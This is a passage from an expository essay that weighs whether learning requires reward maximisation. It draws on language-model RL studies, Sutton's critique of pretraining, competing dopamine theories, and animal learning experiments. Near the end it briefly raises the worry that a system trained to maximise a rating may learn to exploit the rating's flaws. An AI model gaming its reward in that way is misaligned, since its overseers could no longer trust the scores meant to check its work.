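The algorithm helps explain the finding. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem. When each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time. Reward-driven training therefore depends on the model already succeeding sometimes, much as return conditioning depends on examples of the requested return.

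*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that reward-driven training changes the model's choice of token at only a few points, where the original model was uncertain, and usually shifts it towards tokens that model already favoured. Such changes can have a large effect. If a solution has five points at which a wrong choice ruins the answer, a model that chooses correctly 60% of the time at each point solves the problem 8% of the time. At 90%, it solves the problem 59% of the time.

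The same paper introduces ReasonMaxxer, which trains only at these uncertain points by contrasting the base model's own answers. It reports that the method matches or exceeds reward-driven training on maths tests with far less data and computation. If the result holds up, it supports the weak claim in the area where reward has been most successful. But even if the method is called free of reinforcement learning, it still needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Raising the probability of good answers and lowering that of bad ones also resembles a policy gradient step, as long as the answers come from the current model.

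*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* replies that reward can extend what a model can do if training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. It agrees that the hardest problems give standard training no signal. For example, a model that gets each step of a two-step problem right 1% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, and has only a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If easier problems first raise its success on each step to 90%, it can solve the whole problem in 81% of attempts.

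Whether this would be a new ability is partly a matter of definition. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so the correct answer was always possible in principle. But within a realistic number of attempts, the model has gone from almost never solving the problem to usually solving it. The pass@k finding is a good reason to doubt that standard training teaches much new reasoning, but it does not establish a general limit on learning from reward.

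### Whether text prediction has a goal

In his interview with Patel, Sutton objects to language model pretraining itself. Following the computer scientist John McCarthy, he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggests that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton answers that this is not a substantive goal, because predicting the tokens does not influence them. He also says the model learns what a person would say, not what the world will do in response, and does not adjust when something unexpected happens.

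Patel points out that a model can detect partway through a maths problem that its approach is wrong and try another. But this change happens within one answer and does not alter the model's parameters. Sutton is asking for lasting changes from experience, which a model with fixed parameters does not make.

People who see language models as simulators can agree with Sutton that the pretraining loss contains no goal in the outside world and still reject his conclusion. They hold that a model can produce goal-directed behaviour by predicting people who have goals. The base model in Luo and colleagues' experiment solved 63.8% of the problems on one maths test before they gave it any feedback. Sutton may decline to call such a system intelligent under McCarthy's definition, but that doesn't affect whether its answers are correct.

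Sutton's objection has more force as a point about improvement. If the training text contains two conflicting answers, a model trained only to predict text learns how often people give each one, not which is right. Learning which is right requires a check against the world, and both GRPO and feedback conditioning did much better once the model's own answers received feedback. GRPO used a number to maximise as feedback, while feedback conditioning used a written critique. The results therefore support Sutton's claim that feedback is valuable, but not his claim that reward is necessary.

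Sutton makes a partial exception for mathematics, where he accepts that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He considers this closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves. Patel argues that pretraining is a useful starting point because it lets a model get some answers right, and experience can then improve it. Sutton disagrees because he thinks language models have no ground truth. The evidence favours Patel on problems with checkable answers, because reward-driven training works on them only when the model sometimes succeeds. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to eventually overtake those built on human text, as methods that rely on computation have often overtaken those that rely on human knowledge.

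### Which claims the evidence supports

The dialogue and feedback experiments support the weak claim that good behaviour can be learned without reward maximisation. In both, models improved by predicting labelled answers and matched or exceeded a reward-driven baseline. Both experiments were small and used simulated feedback or an automatic measure of quality, and neither compared conditioning with the best reward-driven training available in 2026.

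Pretraining is good evidence for the middle claim, which also excludes reward labels. The base model's maths score came from training on text without reward labels. Feedback conditioning adds a little evidence because its loss is computed only on words, but correctness checks and scores were used to help prepare the training data.

Pretraining a language model leaves the strong claim in dispute, as cloning a skilled driver does. The training loss contains no evaluative signal, but the people who wrote the text had learned from their own successes and failures, and they corrected much of what they published. Developers also select the text, and users specify in their prompts what kind of continuation they want.

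Reward's widespread use does not prove it necessary either. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* describes reward-driven training as researchers' default and argues that it may receive too much investment. Developers may prefer it because a program can check millions of answers with little computation and the software already exists. To show that reward maximisation is necessary, researchers would have to give two copies of a model the same new answers and the same checks, and train only one copy to maximise the results of those checks. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, which comes close to this design, the two approaches tied.

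## The argument from the brain's reward pathways

People who think reward is indispensable often argue from animals rather than from language models. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Animals, and above all people, are the best examples of general learners.
2. Their brains have circuits dedicated to reward.
3. Those circuits train the animal's behaviour.
4. Artificial agents therefore need reward too, if they are to learn as generally as animals do.

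The first premise is plausible, although language models have made it less obvious. The second has strong support. Neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical messenger, into the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions, and many of these neurons respond strongly to rewards. The third premise is much more disputed, because neuroscientists disagree about what the dopamine conveys. The conclusion follows only with a further assumption about how closely artificial agents must resemble animals.

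### Dopamine as a reward prediction error

The standard account of the third premise comes from Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997). *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* proposed that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting rewarding events, much like the reward prediction error in TD learning. The evidence came from experiments recounted by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, in which researchers gave monkeys unexpected drops of fruit juice and watched the neurons fire, then taught the monkeys that a tone or light came before the juice.

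Suppose the juice gives a reward of 10 and the monkey corrects its estimates by half of each error. The cue comes without warning, so the expected reward just before it is 0. The error at the cue is the cue's value, and the error at the juice is 10 minus that value.

| Trial | Error at the cue | Error when the juice is due | Value of the cue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
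| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| After many trials | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Next trial, juice withheld | 10 | −10 | 5 |

The prediction error moves from the juice to the cue as the monkey learns, and becomes negative if the juice doesn't arrive. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, found this pattern in dopamine neurons at the time of the reward. The neurons responded to rewards in early trials, but less as the rewards became predictable. They also responded to rewards that came at unexpected times, and their activity dropped when an expected reward did not come.

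Recordings alone cannot show that dopamine causes learning, so Steinberg and colleagues tested whether it does in rats in 2013. Technology Networks describes their design, which relies on an effect called blocking. A rat first learns that a tone predicts a drink. The experimenters then present the tone and a light together before giving the same drink. The rat learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the drink and the prediction error is close to zero.

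Steinberg and colleagues had made the rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to a laser and stimulated these neurons when the drink arrived in the second stage. If dopamine acts as a prediction error, the stimulation should create an artificial surprise and the rats should learn about the light after all. They did, responding to it more than control rats did when it later appeared alone. Dudman's *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* similarly reports that stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of a reward can be enough to make an animal start and keep seeking rewards.

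This is good evidence that dopamine can drive learning, but it doesn't establish that the animal learns a value. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments that stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned that one event followed another. TD learning would have added the artificial error to the value of the earlier cue. Instead, the rats linked the cues to the events that followed, even when those events were worthless, and the cues gained no value of their own. A rat in the blocking experiment could therefore have learned that the light comes before a drink without first learning that the light is good.

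### Looking back for causes

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct challenge to the standard account. In TD learning, an animal predicts what will follow a cue and then corrects the prediction. In the paper's model, ANCCR, an animal that receives a reward looks back in memory for what came before it. Rewards are much rarer than sights and sounds, so looking back from each reward takes less work than predicting from every cue.

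Suppose an animal meets 60 cues and 40 rewards in an hour, and 36 of the rewards follow a cue. The chance that a cue came before a given reward is 36/40 = 0.9. If a cue precedes only 20% of randomly chosen moments, the cue is a likely cause. The animal can then turn the backward estimate into a forward one by Bayes' rule:

P(reward follows | cue) = P(cue came before | reward) × rewards / cues = 0.9 × 40/60 = 0.6

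In this model, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its causes. A reward is important from the start, and a cue becomes important once the animal has learned that it leads to a reward. The model reproduces many of the classic results, including blocking, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the two accounts predict different results. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core, a part of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors was thought to be strongest. The table gives six of the tests, all on mice that drank sugar water.

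| Test | Prediction-error account | Looking-back account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated drops at random times | response to a drop falls slightly | response rises | rose in every mouse |
| Longer wait since the last drop | smaller response | larger response | larger |
| Delay from cue to drop extended from 3 to 9 seconds | cue response falls | little change | no significant change |
| Cue continues but drops stop | cue response falls to zero as licking stops | stays positive | stayed positive |
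| Two cues in a row before each drop | response to the later cue grows first | both grow together | grew together |
| Dopamine suppressed from the later cue until the drop | no learned behaviour | slower learning | every mouse learned |

The first result is especially hard for the simple prediction-error account to explain. An unpredicted reward should produce the largest possible error, so the response shouldn't grow as the drops become more familiar. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they probably weren't just gradually learning that sugar is pleasant.

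Defenders of the standard account object that the tests ruled out only simple forms of TD learning. *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter by a researcher whose group tests the theory, argues that modified versions can explain some of the results. It also describes a 2020 experiment in which mice ran towards a reward in virtual reality and the experimenters suddenly moved them closer or further away. If the value of a mouse's position jumps from 4 to 7, the prediction error is 3, and a jump back gives −3. Dopamine rose briefly after forward jumps and fell briefly after backward ones, as the formula predicts. Jeong and colleagues say their model reproduces the finding, but the researcher examined the output of their code and disagrees.

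The looking-back model, ANCCR, also has difficulty explaining how dopamine responds to missing rewards. If a cue has a 90% chance of being followed by a reward of 10, its value is 9, so withholding the reward gives a prediction error of −9. If the chance is 10%, the error is −1. Dopamine does fall further when the missing reward was more likely, but according to the essay, ANCCR can reproduce this only with additional, untested assumptions.

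The Jeong group's side also objects to added assumptions. The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, by the head of the laboratory that developed ANCCR, points to "ramps", in which dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward. In the original TD theory, a large error late in the approach raises the values of the earlier steps. On the next run those values already reflect the coming reward, so the late error shrinks, and a well-trained animal should not show a stable ramp. Researchers have changed the theory to allow ramps, but the new version works by a different mechanism from the versions that explain other findings. If researchers can answer any failure with a new version, no experiment could refute the theory. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, links the ramps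 to how closely rewards follow one another.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tried to separate the accounts by giving mice extra rewards. Suppose 100 rewards all follow cue A, and the experimenters add 100 more that do not. The chance that A came before any given reward falls from 1 to 0.5, whether or not another cue signals the extra rewards. If animals learn from this backward-looking probability, their response to A should weaken in both cases. Qian and colleagues found that licking and dopamine responses to the original cue fell when the extra rewards came without warning but stayed the same when another cue signaled them. This fits an account in which animals compare what a cue predicts with what they would otherwise expect, because only the unsignaled rewards raise that expectation.

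A 2026 reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, calls this interpretation premature. Mice that meet several cues before the same reward may come to treat the cues as alike. Every reward in the announced condition still follows some cue, so a general link between cues and rewards would survive and protect the response to the original cue. This explanation is possible, but it adds an assumption to the looking-back model, whose supporters criticise TD learning for needing added assumptions. In a separate experiment, *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that a causal-learning model explained the results better than a standard reinforcement learning model when specific cues became less reliable.

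New evidence on the speed of learning fits the looking-back account well. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone came before sugar water, and varied only the time between trials.

| Time between trials | Trials before mice licked at the tone |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 |
| 60 seconds | 94 |
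| 300 seconds | 16.7 |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 |

Mice that waited 600 seconds between trials instead of 60 needed about a tenth as many trials to learn. Learning took about an hour and a half on either schedule, so the extra trials on the faster one did not speed it up. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials with the shorter wait and 3.6 with the longer one. ANCCR explains this because learning takes place at each reward, at a rate that depends on the time between rewards. Standard TD learning treats the size of the correction as an adjustable number. A defender could make it grow with the time between rewards, but the standard algorithm does not predict that rule.

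The disagreement is still open, but it concerns what an animal does after recognising a reward as important, so it has little effect on whether reward is necessary. The looking-back account still includes an evaluative signal, because the animal must recognise the reward's importance before looking back from it.

### Setting the rate of learning from action

Another alternative keeps reward-driven learning but removes dopamine's role as an error signal. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, distinguish two quantities in any correction:

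change in behaviour = learning rate × error

In the standard account, dopamine carries the error between what an animal expected and what happened. Coddington and colleagues propose that dopamine instead sets the learning rate, while a separate signal carries the error. A burst of dopamine would then make the animal learn more from that moment, but it would not indicate whether things went better or worse than expected. For example, if a mouse collects a reward later than it expected and the error is −2, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a change of −0.2, and a rate of 0.3 gives a change of −0.6.

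Thirsty mice were trained to expect sweetened water one second after the end of a half-second tone. The water came whatever the mice did, but they gradually collected it faster, both by preparing to lick during the delay and by reacting more quickly when it arrived. A model that adjusted the policy directly explained the behaviour of the nine mice better than a comparable model that learned values.

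Coddington and colleagues then built a neural network that learned to control licking, with one unit that behaved like dopamine. When this unit set the learning rate, its activity closely matched the recorded dopamine. When it carried the error instead, the network ended up worse at collecting water. The mice with the largest dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials were the slowest to collect it at the end of training (a correlation of 0.81), whereas the standard account would suggest that a larger teaching signal early on should help. The network reproduced this correlation, but the study used only nine mice, which is few for studying individual differences.

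Dopamine stimulation in the same mice also had effects that fit the model but not value learning. But the model's learning rule belongs to the REINFORCE family of policy gradient methods, and its error measures how quickly the mouse obtains a reward. If Coddington and colleagues are right, the brain may depend less on value functions than the standard account suggests, but it still learns from reward.

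### A teaching signal that ignores reward

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found dopamine activity that does not depend on reward. They trained mice to choose a left or right port depending on whether most of the tones in a burst were high or low, and rewarded correct choices. Dopamine recorded in the ventral striatum behaved much like a reward prediction error, while dopamine in the tail of the striatum accompanied movements to the opposite side of the body and hardly responded to rewards.

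Their explanation is an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it was expected to take it:

error for an action = (1 if taken, 0 if not) − predicted probability

If a mouse goes left after a sound and the predicted probability of that choice was 0.6, the error is 0.4. As the mouse repeats the choice, the prediction rises to 0.9 and the error falls to 0.1. The mouse becomes more likely to go left after that sound, whether or not doing so led to a reward.

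Several results support this. The dopamine signal shrank as the mice learned, and changes in their movements did not explain the decline. It was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound, and larger when an unfamiliar noise replaced the sound. It did not change with the size of the reward or the expected value of the action. When the researchers stimulated dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice chose a port, the mice gradually came to favour the side they chose during stimulation. Stimulation did not immediately affect the choice, and the mice neither sought nor avoided places where they received it.

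Behaviour cloning uses the same formula. When a network chooses among separate actions, the cloning loss changes its score for each action in proportion to this difference. The same is true of a Decision Transformer, except its prediction also depends on the requested return. The tail of the striatum therefore seems to contain a learner that clones the mouse's own behaviour.

This learner has the same weakness as cloning. A mouse that chooses at random goes left half the time after each sound. Its errors for going left are 0.5 when it goes left and −0.5 when it doesn't, so they cancel out and it keeps choosing at random. In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, the value-free learner never learned the task alone. A value-based learner could, and the two together learned faster. Once the value-based learner had begun to favour the correct port, the value-free learner had a good pattern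 to copy.

With training, the copy can come to control choices. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect on choices early in training, but the effect grew consistently once mice chose correctly more than 65% of the time. In trained mice, disabling the region impaired performance. Mice that had lost the region's dopamine input learned more slowly and reached a lower final level of performance. Such a store has an advantage over one that depends on recent rewards because a few missed rewards will not erase it. In the matching region of the primate brain, learned links between objects and actions have lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement.

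Dopamine in this region may do more than record actions. Other laboratories have found that it also responds to threats such as puffs of air and loud sounds, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice. They suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals.

The experiment weakens the assumption that a dopamine signal must be a reward signal. It also provides an example in the brain similar to driver cloning. The cloning learner is trained without reward, but it acquires good behaviour only because another part of the brain used reward to find that behaviour.

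### Learning without food, without dopamine and without an outside reward

The best-known evidence that animals can learn without reward is a 1930 experiment by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik. They put hungry rats in a maze with 14 choice points and counted the wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and improved much less. A third group found no food for the first ten days and made about as many errors as the second. Food appeared on the eleventh day, and on the following runs the third group's errors dropped sharply, to about the level of the group that had always found food.

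One feeding is too little to teach a whole maze by TD learning, because the effect of the food has to spread backwards from the goal. The rats must have learned the layout while exploring without food, and used it once they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning. Similarly, the goal-conditioned agents learned from aimless episodes how to reach many places and were later asked to reach one of them. However, the unfed rats also improved a little, and removal from the maze at the end of a run may have been a small reward.

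Later work complicates the idea that latent learning bypasses the brain's reward circuits. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either cue was linked to food. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues and, later, errors in predicting reward. The reward pathway may therefore also help an animal learn which events follow others, whether or not they involve reward.

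Experiments on mice that cannot make dopamine also separate the dopamine pathway from reward. These mice barely move or eat, so researchers have to restore their dopamine with a drug to keep them alive. In a 2005 study, Siobhan Robinson and colleagues gave the mice caffeine instead, which made them active enough to train in a maze with food in one arm. When the researchers later restored their dopamine, the mice's choices showed that they had already learned where the food was. Dopamine seems to have been more important for pursuing the food than for learning its location. The experiment is evidence that animals can learn from reward without dopamine, but it doesn't test whether they can learn without reward, since the food was still a reward.

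A young male zebra finch learns to sing without food rewards. He memorises an adult's song and then practises, gradually making his own more like it. In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in singing finches while playing a disruptive sound over some repetitions of one syllable, so that the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable, and more when a syllable that was often distorted was not. If half the repetitions are distorted, and an undistorted syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird expects 0.5, so the error is 0.5 for an undistorted syllable and −0.5 for a distorted one. Coddington and colleagues cite the correlation between dopamine and performance errors in song learning as a reason to think that dopamine could guide behaviour directly in mammals too.

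The finch's brain computes the score by comparing what the bird hears with what it expected or intended to sing. No outside signal marks a syllable as good. The score is still a reward by the definition used here, because it is a number that the learner receives after an action.

The four cases bear on the three claims in different ways.

| Case | Where the evaluation comes from | What the case supports |
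|---|---|---|
| Rats exploring without food | food, once it appears | knowledge of a maze can form without reward labels |
| Mice without dopamine | food | reward learning does not always need dopamine |
| Finches practising a song | comparison with an internal standard | good behaviour can be learned without an outside reward |
| The cloning learner in mice | the reward-driven learner it copies | a copy can store good behaviour without using reward |

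The rats come closest to supporting the middle claim, that good behaviour can be learned without reward labels. But they behaved well only after they had learned from food which place was worth reaching, and a rat that used its knowledge of the maze to plan the most rewarding route would have behaved the same way. The finches support the middle claim only if a score that the learner computes for itself does not count as a label. The cloning learner illustrates the weak claim, that good behaviour can be learned without reward maximisation, but only for one part of an animal whose other parts do use reward. None of the cases supports the strong claim, since every animal had some way of telling better outcomes from worse ones.

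### From "brains use it" to "agents need it"

If the third premise is true in its standard form and the brain does learn by TD, then a general learner can use reward. It does not follow that every general learner must, because one working design does not rule out others.

The large number of species with reward circuits is weaker evidence that learning requires reward than it seems. Vertebrates inherited the basic plan of these circuits from common ancestors, so mice, monkeys and finches do not provide independent evidence. Evolution also had to build on existing structures, and animals could not have evolved to train on millions of recorded lives, even if that would have worked better.

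Animals and artificial agents also learn in different circumstances. On the TalkRL podcast, the Oxford neuroscientist Thomas Akam points out that machine learning usually separates training from use, whereas an animal has to behave sensibly throughout its life. Unlike a Decision Transformer, an animal also has no large record of others' actions and returns to learn from before it acts. The argument from animals is therefore more convincing for an agent that has to learn from its own trials in an unfamiliar environment, where the exploration problems of return-conditioned agents are also most serious.

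The brain is also a poor model for an agent that learns from reward alone. Akam describes a classical picture in which the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, may learn to represent the world by predicting its own inputs, and the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, use that representation to learn values from reward. He compares the cortex's learning to self-supervised learning, the method used to pretrain language models. He adds that the picture is too simple, because the cortex also sends signals directly to the areas that control movement. If artificial agents should copy the brain, this is an argument for training them on both prediction and reward, as some language models already are.

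The closest parallel to return conditioning would be a brain that learns which actions preceded each outcome, then chooses actions by specifying a good outcome. None of the dopamine theories above proposes this. In ANCCR, the animal learns what came before a reward, and this backward probability resembles the Decision Transformer's probability of an action given the return that followed. But the animal then converts that probability into a forward prediction and never specifies a desired return.

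Theories of planning are closer to return conditioning. In 2012, Alec Solway and Matthew Botvinick proposed that an animal with a model of its world could choose an action by assuming that it will be rewarded and inferring what it must have done to get the reward. Their proposal conditions on a desired outcome, but it concerns how an animal uses knowledge it already has. It also uses a representation of reward to define the outcome, so it would support the weak claim at most.

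There is good evidence that animals represent particular outcomes when they act. Akam describes experiments in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and then eats as much of that food as it wants. If it then presses less, even in a test with no food, it must have known which outcome the lever produced. After very long training, some animals still press out of habit. A return-conditioned policy could produce the drop in pressing if the rat changed its request, but so could ordinary planning with a learned model, so the experiment doesn't distinguish them.

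### Byrnes's stronger version

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, makes a stronger case than the analogy alone by arguing that reinforcement learning gives brains abilities that no set of labelled examples could. In a 2025 online debate, he asked what it would take to build an AI that could invent a new kind of business, found the company and grow its revenue to a billion dollars a year without human help.

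His opponent proposed to do this by prediction, using a model conditioned on labels that mark recorded behaviour as good enough or not. Byrnes replied that nobody could supply the recordings, because nobody has tried a truly new business plan. Amazon was the first company Jeff Bezos founded, so he did not learn to run it by founding millions of companies and being rewarded for the successful ones.

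Byrnes argues that a person's brain scores its own ideas. He estimates that he has had about a billion ideas in his life, and believes that his brain marked each one as motivating or demotivating, so that he gradually learned to have better ones. Human reviewers could not replace this process, because labelling a billion ideas at one per second would take nearly 32 years without a break, and an outsider would not understand most of them.

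Byrnes's opponent suggested that developers could first build an AI adviser for company founders and use it to gather data, or train a model on more manageable tasks and rely on it to generalise. These routes might work, but proposing them concedes that recordings of the desired behaviour do not yet exist. The experiments on artificial agents support Byrnes on this point. Return-conditioned agents did badly when no recorded episode matched the request, and language models improved much more when given feedback on their own new answers.

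The argument is less successful against the weak claim. Somebody or something has to judge new ideas, but the judgement doesn't have to be a reward that training maximises. A system could score its own ideas and use the scores as labels, much as feedback conditioning uses critiques of maths answers. Byrnes's argument is mainly evidence that an agent needs an evaluative signal for its own attempts, which contradicts the strong claim. It also weakens the middle claim when nobody can specify the goal in advance.

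His account of the brain is also partly conjecture. The dopamine experiments described above measured responses to sugar water, tones, movements and songs. None measured how the brain evaluates a business plan, so assuming that it learns abstract ideas in the same way is an extrapolation.

As a smaller challenge, Byrnes also invented a form of chess in which rooks and bishops can move at most four squares, and asked how anyone could easily build a superhuman player for it without reinforcement learning. Another participant answered that one could take a chess program from before 2017, change the movement rules and slightly lower the value of those two pieces. Such programs search ahead through possible moves and judge positions by rules that people wrote. Byrnes accepted that chess was a bad example and suggested a modified form of Go instead. The exchange shows that someone who confidently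 claims reinforcement learning is necessary can overlook an older method. The chess program still uses an evaluative signal, though, because it scores each position.

The disagreement also affects plans for safer AI. Byrnes's opponent preferred prediction because a system trained to maximise a rating may learn to exploit the rating's flaws. Byrnes replied that if reinforcement learning is the only way to reach powerful capabilities, then planning to avoid it means planning not to build powerful AI. That would be a coherent position, but it would not make such AI safe.

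### How broadly to define reinforcement learning

Byrnes stresses that much of the controversy depends on definitions. He says the brain uses reinforcement learning if the term means anything that follows Edward Thorndike's law of effect, by which actions with satisfying results become more likely, but not if it means only the algorithms that current AI papers call by that name. Psychologists used the term in the broader sense before AI researchers adopted it.

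Byrnes reports that a neuroscientist friend, Eli Sennesh, dislikes the term "reinforcement learning" for two reasons. It suggests that reward is something in the environment, when the brain has to compute it from its own signals. It also suggests that the brain maximises a discounted sum of future rewards, which is a specific mathematical claim. Byrnes keeps the term because he thinks AI researchers would call the brain's algorithm reinforcement learning if somebody published it as software.

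Under the broad definition, reinforcement does not require a brain. In experiments first done by the zoologist Adrian Horridge, decapitated cockroaches and locusts learned to keep a leg raised. One insect's leg received a shock whenever it hung low enough to touch salt water. Another insect's leg received the same shocks at the same times, whatever its position. When the experimenters then tested the two legs separately, the first avoided the shock more often. The consequences of its position had changed its behaviour without any reward pathway in a brain. Byrnes does not think we can learn much about human intelligence from such cases.

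Byrnes's claim about AI is similarly broad, since he holds that some abilities require reinforcement learning "or something functionally equivalent". An agent that repeatedly tries something, keeps its successes and imitates them might well count as equivalent, and Russo's proof that small steps of this kind follow a policy gradient would support Byrnes. A Decision Transformer trained once on fixed recordings doesn't fit so easily, because it favours a high return only when an operator requests one. It could be classed as reinforcement learning by the behaviour it produces, but not by its training rule.
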